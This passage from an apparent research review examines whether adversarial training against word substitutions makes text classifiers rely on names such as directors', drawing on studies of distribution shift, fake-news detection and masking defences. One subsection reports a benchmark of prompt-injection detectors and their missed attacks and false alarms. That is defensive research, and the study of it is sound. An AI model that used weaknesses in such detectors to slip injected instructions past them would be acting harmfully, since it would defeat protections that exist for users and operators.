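When ImageNet-9 images were switched to random backgrounds, the larger network lost 9.7% of its accuracy with ordinary training and 18.9% with the strongest ℓ2 adversarial training. The losses generally grew with the strength of the attack used in training.

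Lower overall accuracy could explain some of this. The strongest ℓ2 training reduced the larger network's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites an earlier finding that less accurate image classifiers rely more on backgrounds. The paper also cites evidence that training data affects reliance on spurious features more than the training method does.

Two comparisons suggest that the robust classifiers' lower accuracy does not fully explain these results. Moayeri and colleagues tested the classifiers on images with noise or blur, which damages objects and backgrounds alike. Accuracy on these images fell only in proportion to the classifiers' lower starting accuracy, but on ObjectNet it fell by more than that. ℓ2 training also increased reliance on backgrounds more than ℓ∞ training did, although each ℓ2 classifier had roughly the same ImageNet accuracy as its ℓ∞ counterpart.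 ObjectNet changes viewpoints and rotations as well as backgrounds, so the ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds results are better evidence about reliance on backgrounds.

The ℓ∞ results are less clear, since some ℓ∞-trained classifiers relied on backgrounds less than ordinary classifiers did. Wang and colleagues' simplified model allows for this, but they did not test the model on these classifiers.

A separate experiment suggests why adversarial training might favour a shortcut. Moayeri and colleagues gave small photographs from five classes a slight red tint and those from five other classes a green one, with some exceptions. They then trained classifiers in the ordinary way and attacked them on test images with the same pattern of tints. Accuracy under attack rose as the tints matched the classes more consistently, by up to four times as much as clean accuracy did. A shortcut can improve robust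 accuracy as long as it stays correlated with the label.

### From backgrounds to names

Image attacks can change the background as well as the object, whereas many substitution attacks cannot change a director's name. According to the linear theory, the incentive to use the name should therefore be stronger than the incentive to use a background. But any one director appears in few reviews, while every photograph has a background, so a text classifier has fewer chances to learn or use each shortcut. Pretrained knowledge of synonyms may also weaken the incentive.

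The ℓ2 results are most relevant to training that shifts a whole text's embeddings, and the ℓ∞ results are most relevant to training in which the attacker chooses freely from each word's substitution set. Neither is very relevant to substitution training that leaves names fixed, because both kinds of image attack could alter the background.

The design of ImageNet-9 would carry over to text more easily than its results. An experimenter could replace the director named in each review first with one whose films usually receive the same label, and then with one chosen at random. Both edits disturb the sentence equally, so the difference in accuracy would isolate the effect of the director's reputation. Comparing this difference between ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers would test the second claim on natural reviews, without planting any names. For directors who appear in only a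 few reviews, generating neighbouring sentences, as Zhang and colleagues did for "actor" and "actress", could supply enough examples.

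## Results under distribution shift

Swapping the names in a test review measures how much a classifier relies on them. Whether that reliance lowers accuracy in practice depends on how the names in later data differ from those in the training data.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate the director Halvorsen with positive reviews. Later reviews could differ in three ways:

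| What happens to the name | Example | Effect on a classifier that relies on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It disappears | The new reviews are of other directors' films | Accuracy falls to what the opinion words alone support |
| It loses its link to the label | Halvorsen's new films get mixed reviews | Accuracy on those reviews falls, towards 50% if the name outweighs the opinion words |
| Its link reverses | Halvorsen's new films mostly get bad reviews | Accuracy on those reviews can fall below 50% |

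Accuracy usually falls least when the name disappears from the test reviews, because the classifier can still use the opinion words and the name no longer misleads it. Such a test can therefore miss heavy reliance on names. Reversing the link between name and label reveals that reliance most clearly. If the name agrees with the label in 80% of reviews, as in the earlier example, a classifier that followed only the name would be right 20% of the time after a full reversal.

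Accuracy can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as unfamiliar vocabulary. Splitting the test reviews by whether the name's old association gives the right answer can separate the causes. Unfamiliar vocabulary should lower accuracy in both groups, but reliance on the name should lower it mainly where the old association is wrong.

Experiments outside text show the pattern clearly. In ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, colour predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods stayed accurate where the link between colour and label held but did badly where it reversed. Adding training data with a reversed link narrowed the gap considerably. With medical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that models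 trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance after an extreme correlation reversed.

Many benchmarks don't include such a reversal. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that in one collection of satellite images, the mix of labels differs between African and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer.

### Names in fake news

Fake news detection is a natural example, because the people and companies that rumours are about change. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted the fake posts that mentioned particular names on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The last column here compares each name's share of fake posts with the share in the whole dataset.

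| Name | Fake posts, 2010–2017 | Fake posts, 2018 | Link to the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 | 67% of 144 | Reversed |
| Nanjing | 69% of 158 | 8% of 51 | Reversed |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 | 27% of 59 | Mostly lost |
| Huawei | 0% of 21 | 23% of 43 | Lost |
| Apple | 62% of 66 | 74% of 86 | Kept |
| Whole dataset | 25% of 10,221 | 20% of 6,128 | |

Zhu and colleagues picked these names as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how common reversals are. Some of the early associations may also have arisen by chance. Posts mentioning Lionel Messi went from 0% fake to 89%, but the early figure comes from eight posts, and eight posts drawn at random from the early data would all be real about one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation for the early Trump figure, because 29 posts drawn the same way would include at most one fake about one time in 400.

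Their method, ENDEF, trains two networks together. One receives only the names in a post and produces a score r_E. The other is an ordinary detector that reads the whole post and produces a score r_P. During training, the predicted probability that the post is fake is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(\alpha\, r_P + (1-\alpha)\, r_E\big)$$

where σ converts a score into a probability and α is 0.8. An additional loss, with a weight of 0.2, trains the names-only network to predict the label by itself. After training, ENDEF discards that network and uses σ(r_P) alone.

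The names-only network is meant to learn that posts about Trump are usually real, so that the detector gains less from learning the same thing. But the detector can still learn it, because it also reads the names and the names-only network's score has a weight of only 0.2 in the combined prediction.

Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five detectors, trained them on posts up to 2017 and tested them on posts from 2018. Macro F1 on Weibo rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points, with the smallest gain for BERT (from 0.760 to 0.771). On GossipCop, an English dataset, the gains were 0.1 to 1.1 points. GossipCop's articles are about five times as long as Weibo's posts, and Zhu and colleagues suggest the extra text gives a detector more to use besides names.

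The detectors were also tested on ten months of data from a working system in 2021, with 30,977 real items and 774 fake ones. For business reasons, only relative changes were published. Macro F1 rose by between 0.6% and 2.6%, although one detector's accuracy fell by 0.8%. Accuracy matters little here, since a detector that labelled every item real would be 97.6% accurate.

These results support part of the hypothesis's third claim, since they show that the link between names and labels can change within a year and that a method aimed at names improves later accuracy. They don't isolate the cause of the improvement, because ENDEF's training also randomly deleted or masked words and names, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the two parts separately. Nor did they report separate accuracy for posts containing names whose link to the labels had changed. None of the five detectors was trained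 on adversarial examples, so the study doesn't test whether training against word substitutions makes the problem worse.

### When a later test set hides a shortcut

Testing on newer data reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut's link to the label has changed. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular fake news corpus in which all the real articles came from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones came from other outlets. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Training on earlier articles and testing on later ones barely reduced performance, presumably because the sources and their styles stayed the same.

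Removing the agency's name, the topic labels and duplicate articles lowered the F1 score of a simple linear classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma found that the remaining evidence was in the outlets' writing styles. It was spread over so many words that the classifier still scored 0.926 after the 1,000 most heavily weighted ones were deleted. A classifier can therefore do without a name that almost perfectly predicts the label, because other shortcuts carry the same information.

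When the test articles covered different topics, the linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Most of that drop came from a change in the balance of real and fake articles, and restoring the original balance raised the score to 0.943. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 5.2 points for the linear classifier and 12.9 points for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, all of Verma's classifiers ranked true and false claims little better than chance.

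Replacing the names is a more direct test than waiting for the news to change. *LiveFact* (2026), a fake news benchmark for language models, includes a version in which another language model has replaced the entities. An audit found that 98.5% of the altered samples were consistent and needed no correction. This version is meant to catch models that have memorised the answers, but it could also show how much a detector depends on familiar names.

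### Cross-domain accuracy after adversarial training

The evidence most favourable to adversarial training on new data comes from A2T. Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, with three runs each, and tested them on a dataset from another domain. A2T takes replacement words from a synonym space, while a variant called A2T-MLM uses words predicted by BERT. Both choose from the top 20 candidates for a word and replace at most 10% of the words in a text. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

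| Training data → test data | BERT, A2T | RoBERTa, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | RoBERTa, A2T-MLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB → Yelp | +0.37 | +0.32 | −1.46 | +0.39 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → Yelp | −2.15 | +0.03 | −5.28 | −0.49 |
| Yelp → IMDB | +0.93 | −0.08 | −3.30 | −1.50 |
| SNLI → MNLI | +0.45 | +0.22 | −2.41 | −2.84 |

A2T improved accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, and Yoo and Qi conclude that it can help a classifier generalise. But every gain was smaller than one point, and the drop in BERT's accuracy after training on Rotten Tomatoes nearly cancelled them, leaving an average change of 0.01 points. A safer conclusion is that A2T made classifiers harder to attack and had little effect on their accuracy in other domains.

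A2T-MLM lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on average. Yoo and Qi think this happened because BERT's suggestions fit the sentence but often change its meaning. This is compatible with the theory that bad replacements make opinion words less reliable and push a classifier towards other cues. But training on mislabeled texts would also lower accuracy, even if the classifier learned no shortcut. The result also isn't evidence about names that the attack leaves unchanged, because BERT can suggest replacements for names.

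None of these shifts is a good test of reliance on names. As noted earlier, the names in film reviews mostly don't appear in Yelp reviews. SNLI consists of sentence pairs based on image captions, which probably contain few names. A2T could have increased reliance on names considerably without affecting these figures.

Yoo and Qi's claim about interpretability rests on the deletion scores described earlier. It has a similar weakness, because the influential words that LIME finds could include names. After A2T training, BERT's score rose from 7.8 to 10.7 on IMDB, but only from 33.4 to 34.3 on Rotten Tomatoes and from 12.8 to 13.2 on Yelp. RoBERTa's scores were all close to zero or negative, which suggests that LIME had largely failed to find the words that influenced RoBERTa's predictions.

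### Accuracy on new data and on altered text

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, asked whether methods meant to improve accuracy on new data also make models more robust. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and BERT on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. They compared ordinary training with four alternatives:

- **Extra datasets** for the same task.
- **Random edits** to the training text, such as synonym swaps.
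- **Debiasing**, which models known biases separately during training.
- **Filtering**, which removes the 90% of examples that are easiest to get right without understanding the task.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data, on new datasets, and on test data altered by six automatic methods. For question answering, accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

| Training | SNLI: ordinary | New data | Altered | Questions: ordinary | New data | Altered |
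| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% | 63.8% | 32.9% | 59.5% |
| Extra datasets | 87.8% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 42.7% | 61.0% |
| Random edits | 87.2% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 32.4% | 60.5% |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 64.6% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.8% | 64.3% | 49.6% | 21.4% | 47.4% |

Gokhale and colleagues conclude that more data generally helps with both new and altered text, while filtering damages robustness. The second conclusion is open to question. The filtered SNLI model did equally poorly on altered and unaltered text, so the alterations themselves don't appear to have hurt it. With ordinary training, scores were about ten points lower on altered text.

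Filtering's gain on new data for SNLI came entirely from one test, HANS. In HANS, two sentences can share many words even though the second doesn't follow from the first, so a model that uses word overlap as a shortcut does poorly. With ordinary training, accuracy on two of the three parts of HANS was 28% and 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Filtering weakened the shortcut and raised these figures to 46% and 39%. Average accuracy on the seven other measures was 68.4% with or without filtering.

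The study has limited bearing on adversarial training. Its text method closest to adversarial training makes random edits instead of searching for the most damaging change. Only the image experiments included such a search. For classifiers of handwritten digits, it raised average accuracy on three new datasets from 46.0% to 53.2% and improved robustness. None of the text experiments isolates a change in how names correlate with labels.

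### Human attackers

Training on one automatic attack often helps against others. For example, Yoo and Qi found that A2T reduced the success rate of PWWS against BERT on IMDB from 87.5% to 70.9%. But people trying to fool a classifier can do more than replace words with near-synonyms.

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested whether training on automatic attacks prepares a classifier for human ones. They used ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which people wrote the second sentence to fool a classifier, over three rounds against increasingly strong models. They trained a large BERT classifier on the human attacks from round 1, either alone or with automatically generated examples based on them.

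| Added to the human attacks | Accuracy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler examples | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack examples | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitations of human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Word substitutions greatly reduced accuracy on round 1 and made little difference on round 3. A language model that had learned from the round 1 attacks produced the imitations, mostly by recombining phrases from those attacks. A small classifier steered the model towards text that fitted the intended label. On a hate speech task, word substitutions helped slightly against the current round of attacks, half of which were themselves small edits, but not against later rounds.

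Wrong labels are one possible explanation. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and found that 51% of the TextFooler examples had the correct label, compared with 78% of the imitations. But examples from a simpler imitation method still raised accuracy on round 2 to 39.1%, even though only 39% of them had correct labels. The kind of change made to the examples therefore seems to matter as well as the accuracy of their labels.

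The study is a reason not to treat resistance to word substitution as general robustness, but it does not support any particular link in the hypothesis. Sinha and colleagues used TextFooler to alter the examples in advance instead of repeatedly attacking the classifier during training. They also did not sort the human attacks by the weakness each one exploited, so we cannot tell how many involved names.

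### Whether benchmarks on new data reveal shortcuts

Researchers often treat accuracy on a new dataset as a sign that a model avoids shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this assumption on ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

They measured reliance on five known shortcuts directly. For each one, they split SQuAD's test questions by whether the shortcut led to the right answer and calculated how much accuracy fell when it didn't. They then ranked the models from least to most reliant and compared this ranking with the ranking by accuracy on each dataset. One of the shortcuts, entity match, is to answer with the first entity of the right type, such as the first person mentioned after a "who" question. The agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, was as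 follows:

| Test dataset | Agreement for all shortcuts | Agreement for entity match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Accuracy on SearchQA and Natural Questions predicted shortcut reliance much less well than accuracy on SQuAD's own test set. For entity match, only NewsQA accuracy was a better predictor than SQuAD accuracy, and only slightly. Even where accuracy predicted reliance well, the relationship may partly reflect general ability, because larger models tend to be more accurate on every dataset and less reliant on shortcuts. With only ten models, small differences between the datasets mean little.

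A new dataset can fail as a test because it contains the same shortcuts as the training data. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA, its accuracy on SQuAD fell by an average of 15.3% where the shortcuts didn't work, compared with 3.2% for a model trained on SQuAD. When two datasets share a shortcut, relying on it can improve a model's score on the new data. The same could happen with film reviews from two websites, because a director who is popular on one is probably popular on the other.

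Entity match depends on a name's type and position, not on a particular name's association with a label, so these figures don't apply directly to text classification. But they are a reason to doubt that results such as A2T's accuracy on Yelp are good evidence about shortcuts. Nobody has shown that a film-review classifier's accuracy on Yelp indicates how much it relies on names.

### Detectors in new domains and formats

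Distribution shifts still cause large errors in recent classifiers. *When Benchmarks Lie* found an 8.4-point performance gap when a malicious-prompt classifier based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was tested on datasets left out of its training. Seven standard methods for improving performance in new domains failed to close the gap.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, counted missed attacks and false alarms separately. They tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. DistilBERT was highly accurate on ordinary test data, but its errors in specialised domains varied widely:

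| Domain | Attacks missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Legal | 0.8% | 25.4% |
| Code | 56.5% | 2.9% |

The figures for legal text varied greatly between training runs, so the 25.4% false alarm rate is only a rough estimate. A simple linear classifier had almost the same rate on legal text (25.2%) but missed only 8.4% of attacks in code. An average over the four domains would hide that the errors are mainly false alarms in one domain and mainly missed attacks in another. Tests on names also need to report the two types of error separately, because a name that has lost its link to positive reviews will mostly cause false positives.

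Reformatting caused even more false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless texts about subjects such as computer security and wrapped them in JSON (a common data format), padded them with other text, or added an opening that resembled system instructions. The three detectors they had trained flagged 78% to 81% of the reformatted texts as attacks. The texts were already difficult, since the same detectors flagged 38% to 47% of the larger set they came from. Of two ready-made injection detectors, one flagged 45% of the reformatted texts and the other all of them.

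Shire and Kim suggest that the detectors learned words and formats that accompany attacks in the training data but also occur in harmless text, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, training on synonym substitutions would probably not help much, because swapping words does not change a text's format.

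## Defences that hide part of the input

Some defences hide words from the classifier instead of training it on altered ones. A hidden word can't affect the prediction, whether an attacker put it there or it is a shortcut, such as the name of a well-regarded director. Hiding words could therefore reduce both vulnerability to attack and reliance on shortcuts, but most studies have measured only the first.

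### Voting on masked copies

Masking replaces a word with a blank symbol. RanMASK, a 2023 method, randomly masks most of the words in every training text, typically 80% to 95%, and trains the classifier on the rest. To classify a new text, it makes many copies, masks a different random selection of words in each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses RanMASK as its main point of comparison.

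The vote comes with a guarantee that needs only a short calculation. Suppose that a text has n words, that each copy shows k of them, and that an attacker has changed d. If all the changed words are hidden in a copy, that copy is identical to one made from the original text, so the classifier gives the same answer. The attack can affect only the copies that show at least one changed word, and their share is

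$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In a 50-word review with five words visible and two words changed, the first changed word is hidden with probability 45/50. If it is hidden, the second is also hidden with probability 44/49. The probability that at least one changed word is visible is therefore Δ = 1 − (45 × 44)/(50 × 49), or about 0.19. The attack can change at most about 19% of the votes, so with two classes it cannot overturn a majority of more than about 69%. With more than two classes, the winner needs a lead of more than about 38 points over the runner-up, because each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up.

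This argument holds for any replacement words, including synonyms, antonyms, nonsense and other people's names, so RanMASK has no uncovered tokens. Jia and colleagues' interval method gives a guarantee that holds even if every word in a review changes at once, but only for replacements on a fixed list. RanMASK's guarantee covers only a few changes at a time. When 90% of the words are hidden, even a unanimous vote protects against at most six changes, however long the text is.

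The 50-word review has more than two million possible copies, so in practice the vote uses only a sample of them. Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 copies to predict a label and 4,000 to calculate the guarantee. Because of this sampling, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each text.

### How often a name is visible

The same formula gives the share of copies in which a name appears at least once. For the 50-word review with five words visible:

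| Words changed, or mentions of a name | Copies that show at least one | Majority that is safe if all of them change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 19% | 69% |
| 3 | 28% | 78% |
| 5 | 42% | 92% |
| 7 | 55% | None |

If a review mentions the name "Halvorsen" once, the classifier sees it in only 10% of the masked copies and has to learn from other words in the rest. Swapping the name can then change at most 10% of the votes, which limits how much the classifier can rely on it. If the review mentions Halvorsen five times, the name is visible in 42% of copies and could decide many close votes. Random masking therefore biases the classifier towards evidence that a text repeats, and this favours a repeated shortcut as much as a repeated opinion.

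Masking also hides the opinion words, which makes names more useful to the classifier during training. If the review contains six opinion words and one mention of Halvorsen, 58% of the copies that show the name show none of the opinion words. In those copies the name may be the best evidence available, so training rewards the classifier for using it. With the full text, the opinion words would always be present and the name would add little. Random masking could therefore cause the classifier to learn more about Halvorsen, even as it limits how much the name can affect the vote.

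In this example, if the opinion words outweigh the name whenever both are visible, swapping the name changes about 6% of the votes, or 24% if the name is mentioned five times. Nobody seems to have compared these limits with the actual effect of swapping names in a masked classifier.

Shortcuts that are spread over a whole text survive hiding even better than repeated names do. For example, a random tenth of a news article would still contain some of the outlet's writing style, which revealed the label in Verma's fake news corpus.

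### Meanings that need several words

Random masking often removes part of a phrase whose meaning depends on two or more words together. If the 50-word review calls a film "not perfect", a copy shows both words with probability (5 × 4)/(50 × 49), or about 0.8%. It shows "perfect" without "not", which is misleading, 9.2% of the time, or about 11 times as often. A three-word phrase appears in full in about one copy in 2,000.

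If the review has no other clear opinion words, the vote can easily go the wrong way, and the certificate will then apply to a wrong answer, because it guarantees only that the answer is stable. Training on such copies also weakens a core feature, because it teaches the classifier that "perfect" often appears in negative reviews.

The same problem arises when a director's name changes what a word like "disturbing" implies, because the classifier needs to see both.

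### Accuracy with most words hidden

Huang and colleagues' own method, CERT-ED, deletes words instead of replacing them with blanks. This extends the guarantee to attackers who insert or delete words. For example, if a copy omits an inserted word, what is left could also have come from the original text. With a deletion rate p, the largest number of edits r that the guarantee covers is

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

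where μ₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's.

They trained RoBERTa classifiers on five datasets, including spam, unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews), and tried hiding 80%, 90% and 95% of the words. For each dataset, the table gives clean accuracy at the hiding rate they highlighted.

| Dataset | Average words | Share hidden | Ordinary | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
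| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% |

Film reviews were affected most and also had weak guarantees, with a median of two protected edits, compared with six for spam and LUN. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is sensitive to small changes, such as a different name or the presence of "not". That fits the calculation for "not perfect", but they didn't test this explanation by swapping names or removing negations.

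At 95% masking, RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB fell to 50.00%, the score a classifier would get by giving every review in this balanced test set the same label. CERT-ED kept about the same number of words, roughly 12 per review, and was still 85.6% accurate, so sensitivity to names or negation can't explain a fall that large. Huang and colleagues suggest that long stretches of blanks may disrupt the underlying model. But RanMASK still worked with even longer stretches on SatNews, so my guess is that the cause was a failed training run rather than a general limit.

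The high scores on LUN are not fully reassuring, because a classifier that identifies unreliable news from a tenth of each article's words probably isn't using the article's argument or the accuracy of its facts. It may be using the sources' vocabulary and style, though the study did not test this.

Both methods made attacks much harder. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 8.0% for ordinary RoBERTa, 53.0% for RanMASK and 54.0% for CERT-ED. Under BERT-Attack it was 9.2%, 52.4% and 55.3%. These numbers somewhat overstate the defences' robustness, because the experimenters counted any attack still running after ten minutes as a failure, and classifiers that vote on 100 copies are slow to attack. The Clare attack ran out of time on every SatNews article, so accuracy under attack was the same as clean accuracy.

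### Masking a smaller share

Defensive Dual Masking (DDM) hides much less of the text and needs no vote. In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) insert blanks at the start of each training text, equal to 20% of its length, without hiding any of its words. At test time, they blank out the 20% of words that are rarest in the training data, because attacks often replace common words with unusual ones.

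DDM raised a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack from 10.3% to 76.3%, while clean accuracy went from 91.4% to 91.9%. On news topics, accuracy under attack rose from 19.1% to 82.3%. The DDM paper lists RanMASK at 22.0% on IMDB under the same attack, but Huang and colleagues measured 53.0%. Most of the paper's figures for competing methods come from earlier publications that used different models and settings, so the ranking of methods is much less certain than the improvement over plain BERT.

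Both steps contribute to the combined method's 76.3% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler. Training with inserted blanks gave 31.9% without masking at test time, and masking rare words at test time gave 43.7% with an ordinarily trained classifier. Training with inserted blanks and then replacing random words instead of rare ones gave 44.7%, so much of the combined method's accuracy depended on choosing the right words.

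In attacked IMDB reviews, 69% of the words DDM masked were ones the attacker had not changed. These probably include many names. A surname that appears in a few dozen of 25,000 training reviews is rarer than most of the words around it, so DDM would usually mask it.

If so, DDM reduces reliance on rare names as a side effect. The selection rule uses word counts and ignores the labels, so it can't learn a shortcut. But the training reviews keep all their names, so the classifier can still learn whatever associations they have. At test time, DDM may leave a very common name visible, with its full effect on the prediction, while masking a rare opinion word such as "slipshod". Yang and colleagues did not report how often DDM masked names or how swapping them changed the predictions. An attacker who knew the rule could also favour common replacement words, which the standard attacks in the main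 comparison do not do.

Random masking can also serve purely as a regulariser, a change to training that discourages overfitting. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) trained on text that mixes two languages, hiding random tokens, and tested on complete texts. The table gives weighted F1 scores for sentiment in Spanish-English text.

| Model | No masking | 10% masked | 30% masked | 50% masked |
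| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.510 | 0.527 | 0.518 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.492 | 0.540 | 0.512 | 0.457 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 0.520 | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.431 |

Masking 10% helped all three models, though the gains for language identification on Spanish-English text were tiny (from 0.969 to 0.971 for multilingual BERT). Part-of-speech tagging accuracy fell steadily as the masking rate rose. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to less dependence on individual words. They tested neither attacks nor shortcuts, and the visibility calculation gives reason for doubt. At a 10% masking rate, a name that occurs once stays visible 90% of the time, so the training discourages reliance on it far less than RanMASK does.

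### Hiding keywords

Masking could reduce a classifier's reliance on certain words more efficiently if it targeted those words. In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) found them by taking an ordinarily trained classifier and adding up its attention to each word over the whole training set. They used the ten words with the highest totals in each class as keywords, so a two-class sentiment task had 20 keywords.

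A new classifier then trains on the complete texts with two extra tasks:

- **Reconstruction.** Training hides each keyword with probability 50%, and the model has to predict the missing words from their context.
- **Low confidence without context.** Training hides each of the other words with probability 90%, and the model has to give every class the same probability.

The second task discourages the classifier from predicting a label from isolated keywords. Both extra losses have weights of 0.001 or less, and no part of the input is hidden at test time.

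The largest gain was for BERT trained on food reviews and tested on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, where accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%. On IMDB, the food-review classifier improved from 77.3% to 85.6%. The classifier trained on IMDB improved only from 92.9% to 93.6% on food reviews. Each classifier's accuracy in its own domain barely changed.

Moon and colleagues say that choosing proper keywords is crucial, but their comparisons are mixed. With only the reconstruction task, models trained on food reviews and tested on SST-2 scored 78.8% with random keywords and 75.6% with attention-based keywords. Models trained on SST-2 and tested on food reviews scored 78.0% with random keywords and 90.1% with attention-based keywords.

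An ordinary classifier can learn a shortcut, which is useful here because MASKER will then select the shortcut as a keyword. But it is unlikely to select rare names, because the attention score is a sum over all the training texts. A director's name that appears in 50 reviews has little chance of reaching the top 20. A second version of MASKER ranks words by how exclusively they occur in one class. With only two classes, its formula gives a score of zero to any word that occurs in both, so one negative review containing Halvorsen's name is enough to prevent the name from being selected.

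The evidence that MASKER changes what a classifier relies on is mainly examples. After training on food reviews, one of ordinary BERT's most influential words was "moonlight", while MASKER's included "astonishing". These examples are encouraging, but better accuracy in a new domain could have other causes, and the study did not test for this by swapping or removing shortcuts.

### Selectors that learn from the labels

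In a rationale model, one network selects the text that another network sees, and both usually learn from the labels. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) asked in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* whether the selector would learn to leave out text that an attacker had added. They inserted irrelevant sentences, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer's appearance.

They compared an ordinary BERT classifier with two rationale models, VIB and SPECTRA. The table gives accuracy before and after the insertion.

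| Reviews | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer, appearance | 93.8% → 59.5% | 93.8% → 88.0% | 95.4% → 89.7% |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 99.5% → 79.3% | 94.0% → 59.3% | 94.5% → 51.3% |

Selecting words helped greatly on beer reviews but hurt on hotel reviews. The hotel selector had learned that "clean" and "dirty" matter, and VIB kept those adjectives 98.5% of the time even when the inserted sentence was about a car. On beer reviews, it kept "horrible" and "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time. When the selector picks a misleading word, hiding the rest of the text removes evidence that could have outweighed it.

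A selector that learns from the labels can therefore learn a shortcut as easily as a classifier can. If "Halvorsen" predicts positive reviews, keeping the name lowers the training loss. Human guidance did not solve the problem. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Chen and colleagues trained VIB to match the evidence people had marked. The inserted sentences then lowered its accuracy by 8.8 points, compared with 5.2 without this guidance, because the selector kept more of them.

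Showing the selector examples of what to ignore worked better. Chen and colleagues added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training text and penalised the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, VIB kept the attacker's sentence in 9% of cases instead of 56%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%. The drop in selection directly measures reduced reliance, but only on text unrelated to the label. Training would still favour selecting a name that predicts the label in the training data.

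### The information bottleneck

VIB limits how much the selector may keep by means of an information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps as little of the input as possible while still predicting the label. If X is the text, Y its label and T the compressed version, the objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y;T) + \beta\, I(X;T)$$

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets the strength of the compression.

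The objective does not distinguish cues that determine the label from cues that only correlate with it. In the theory section's worked example, the opinion word agrees with the label in 90% of reviews and the name in 80%. The word therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about an evenly balanced label and the name 0.28, so a bottleneck with room for one cue would keep the word. If an attacker can reverse the word in 20% of reviews, it carries only 0.14 bits, and the bottleneck would keep the name. Combining a bottleneck with substitution training could thus increase reliance on an unattacked name.

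Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, compressed BERT's representation of the whole text instead of selecting words. They did this by inserting a layer 100 or 200 numbers wide between BERT and the final classifier. On 200 IMDB reviews, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 0.8% to 52.2%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 91.5%. Adding FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that shifts embeddings, raised accuracy under attack to 64.3%. On SST-2 the bottleneck gave a smaller gain, from 25.3% to 37.6%. Compressing too strongly blurred the boundary between the classes and made the classifier easier to attack.

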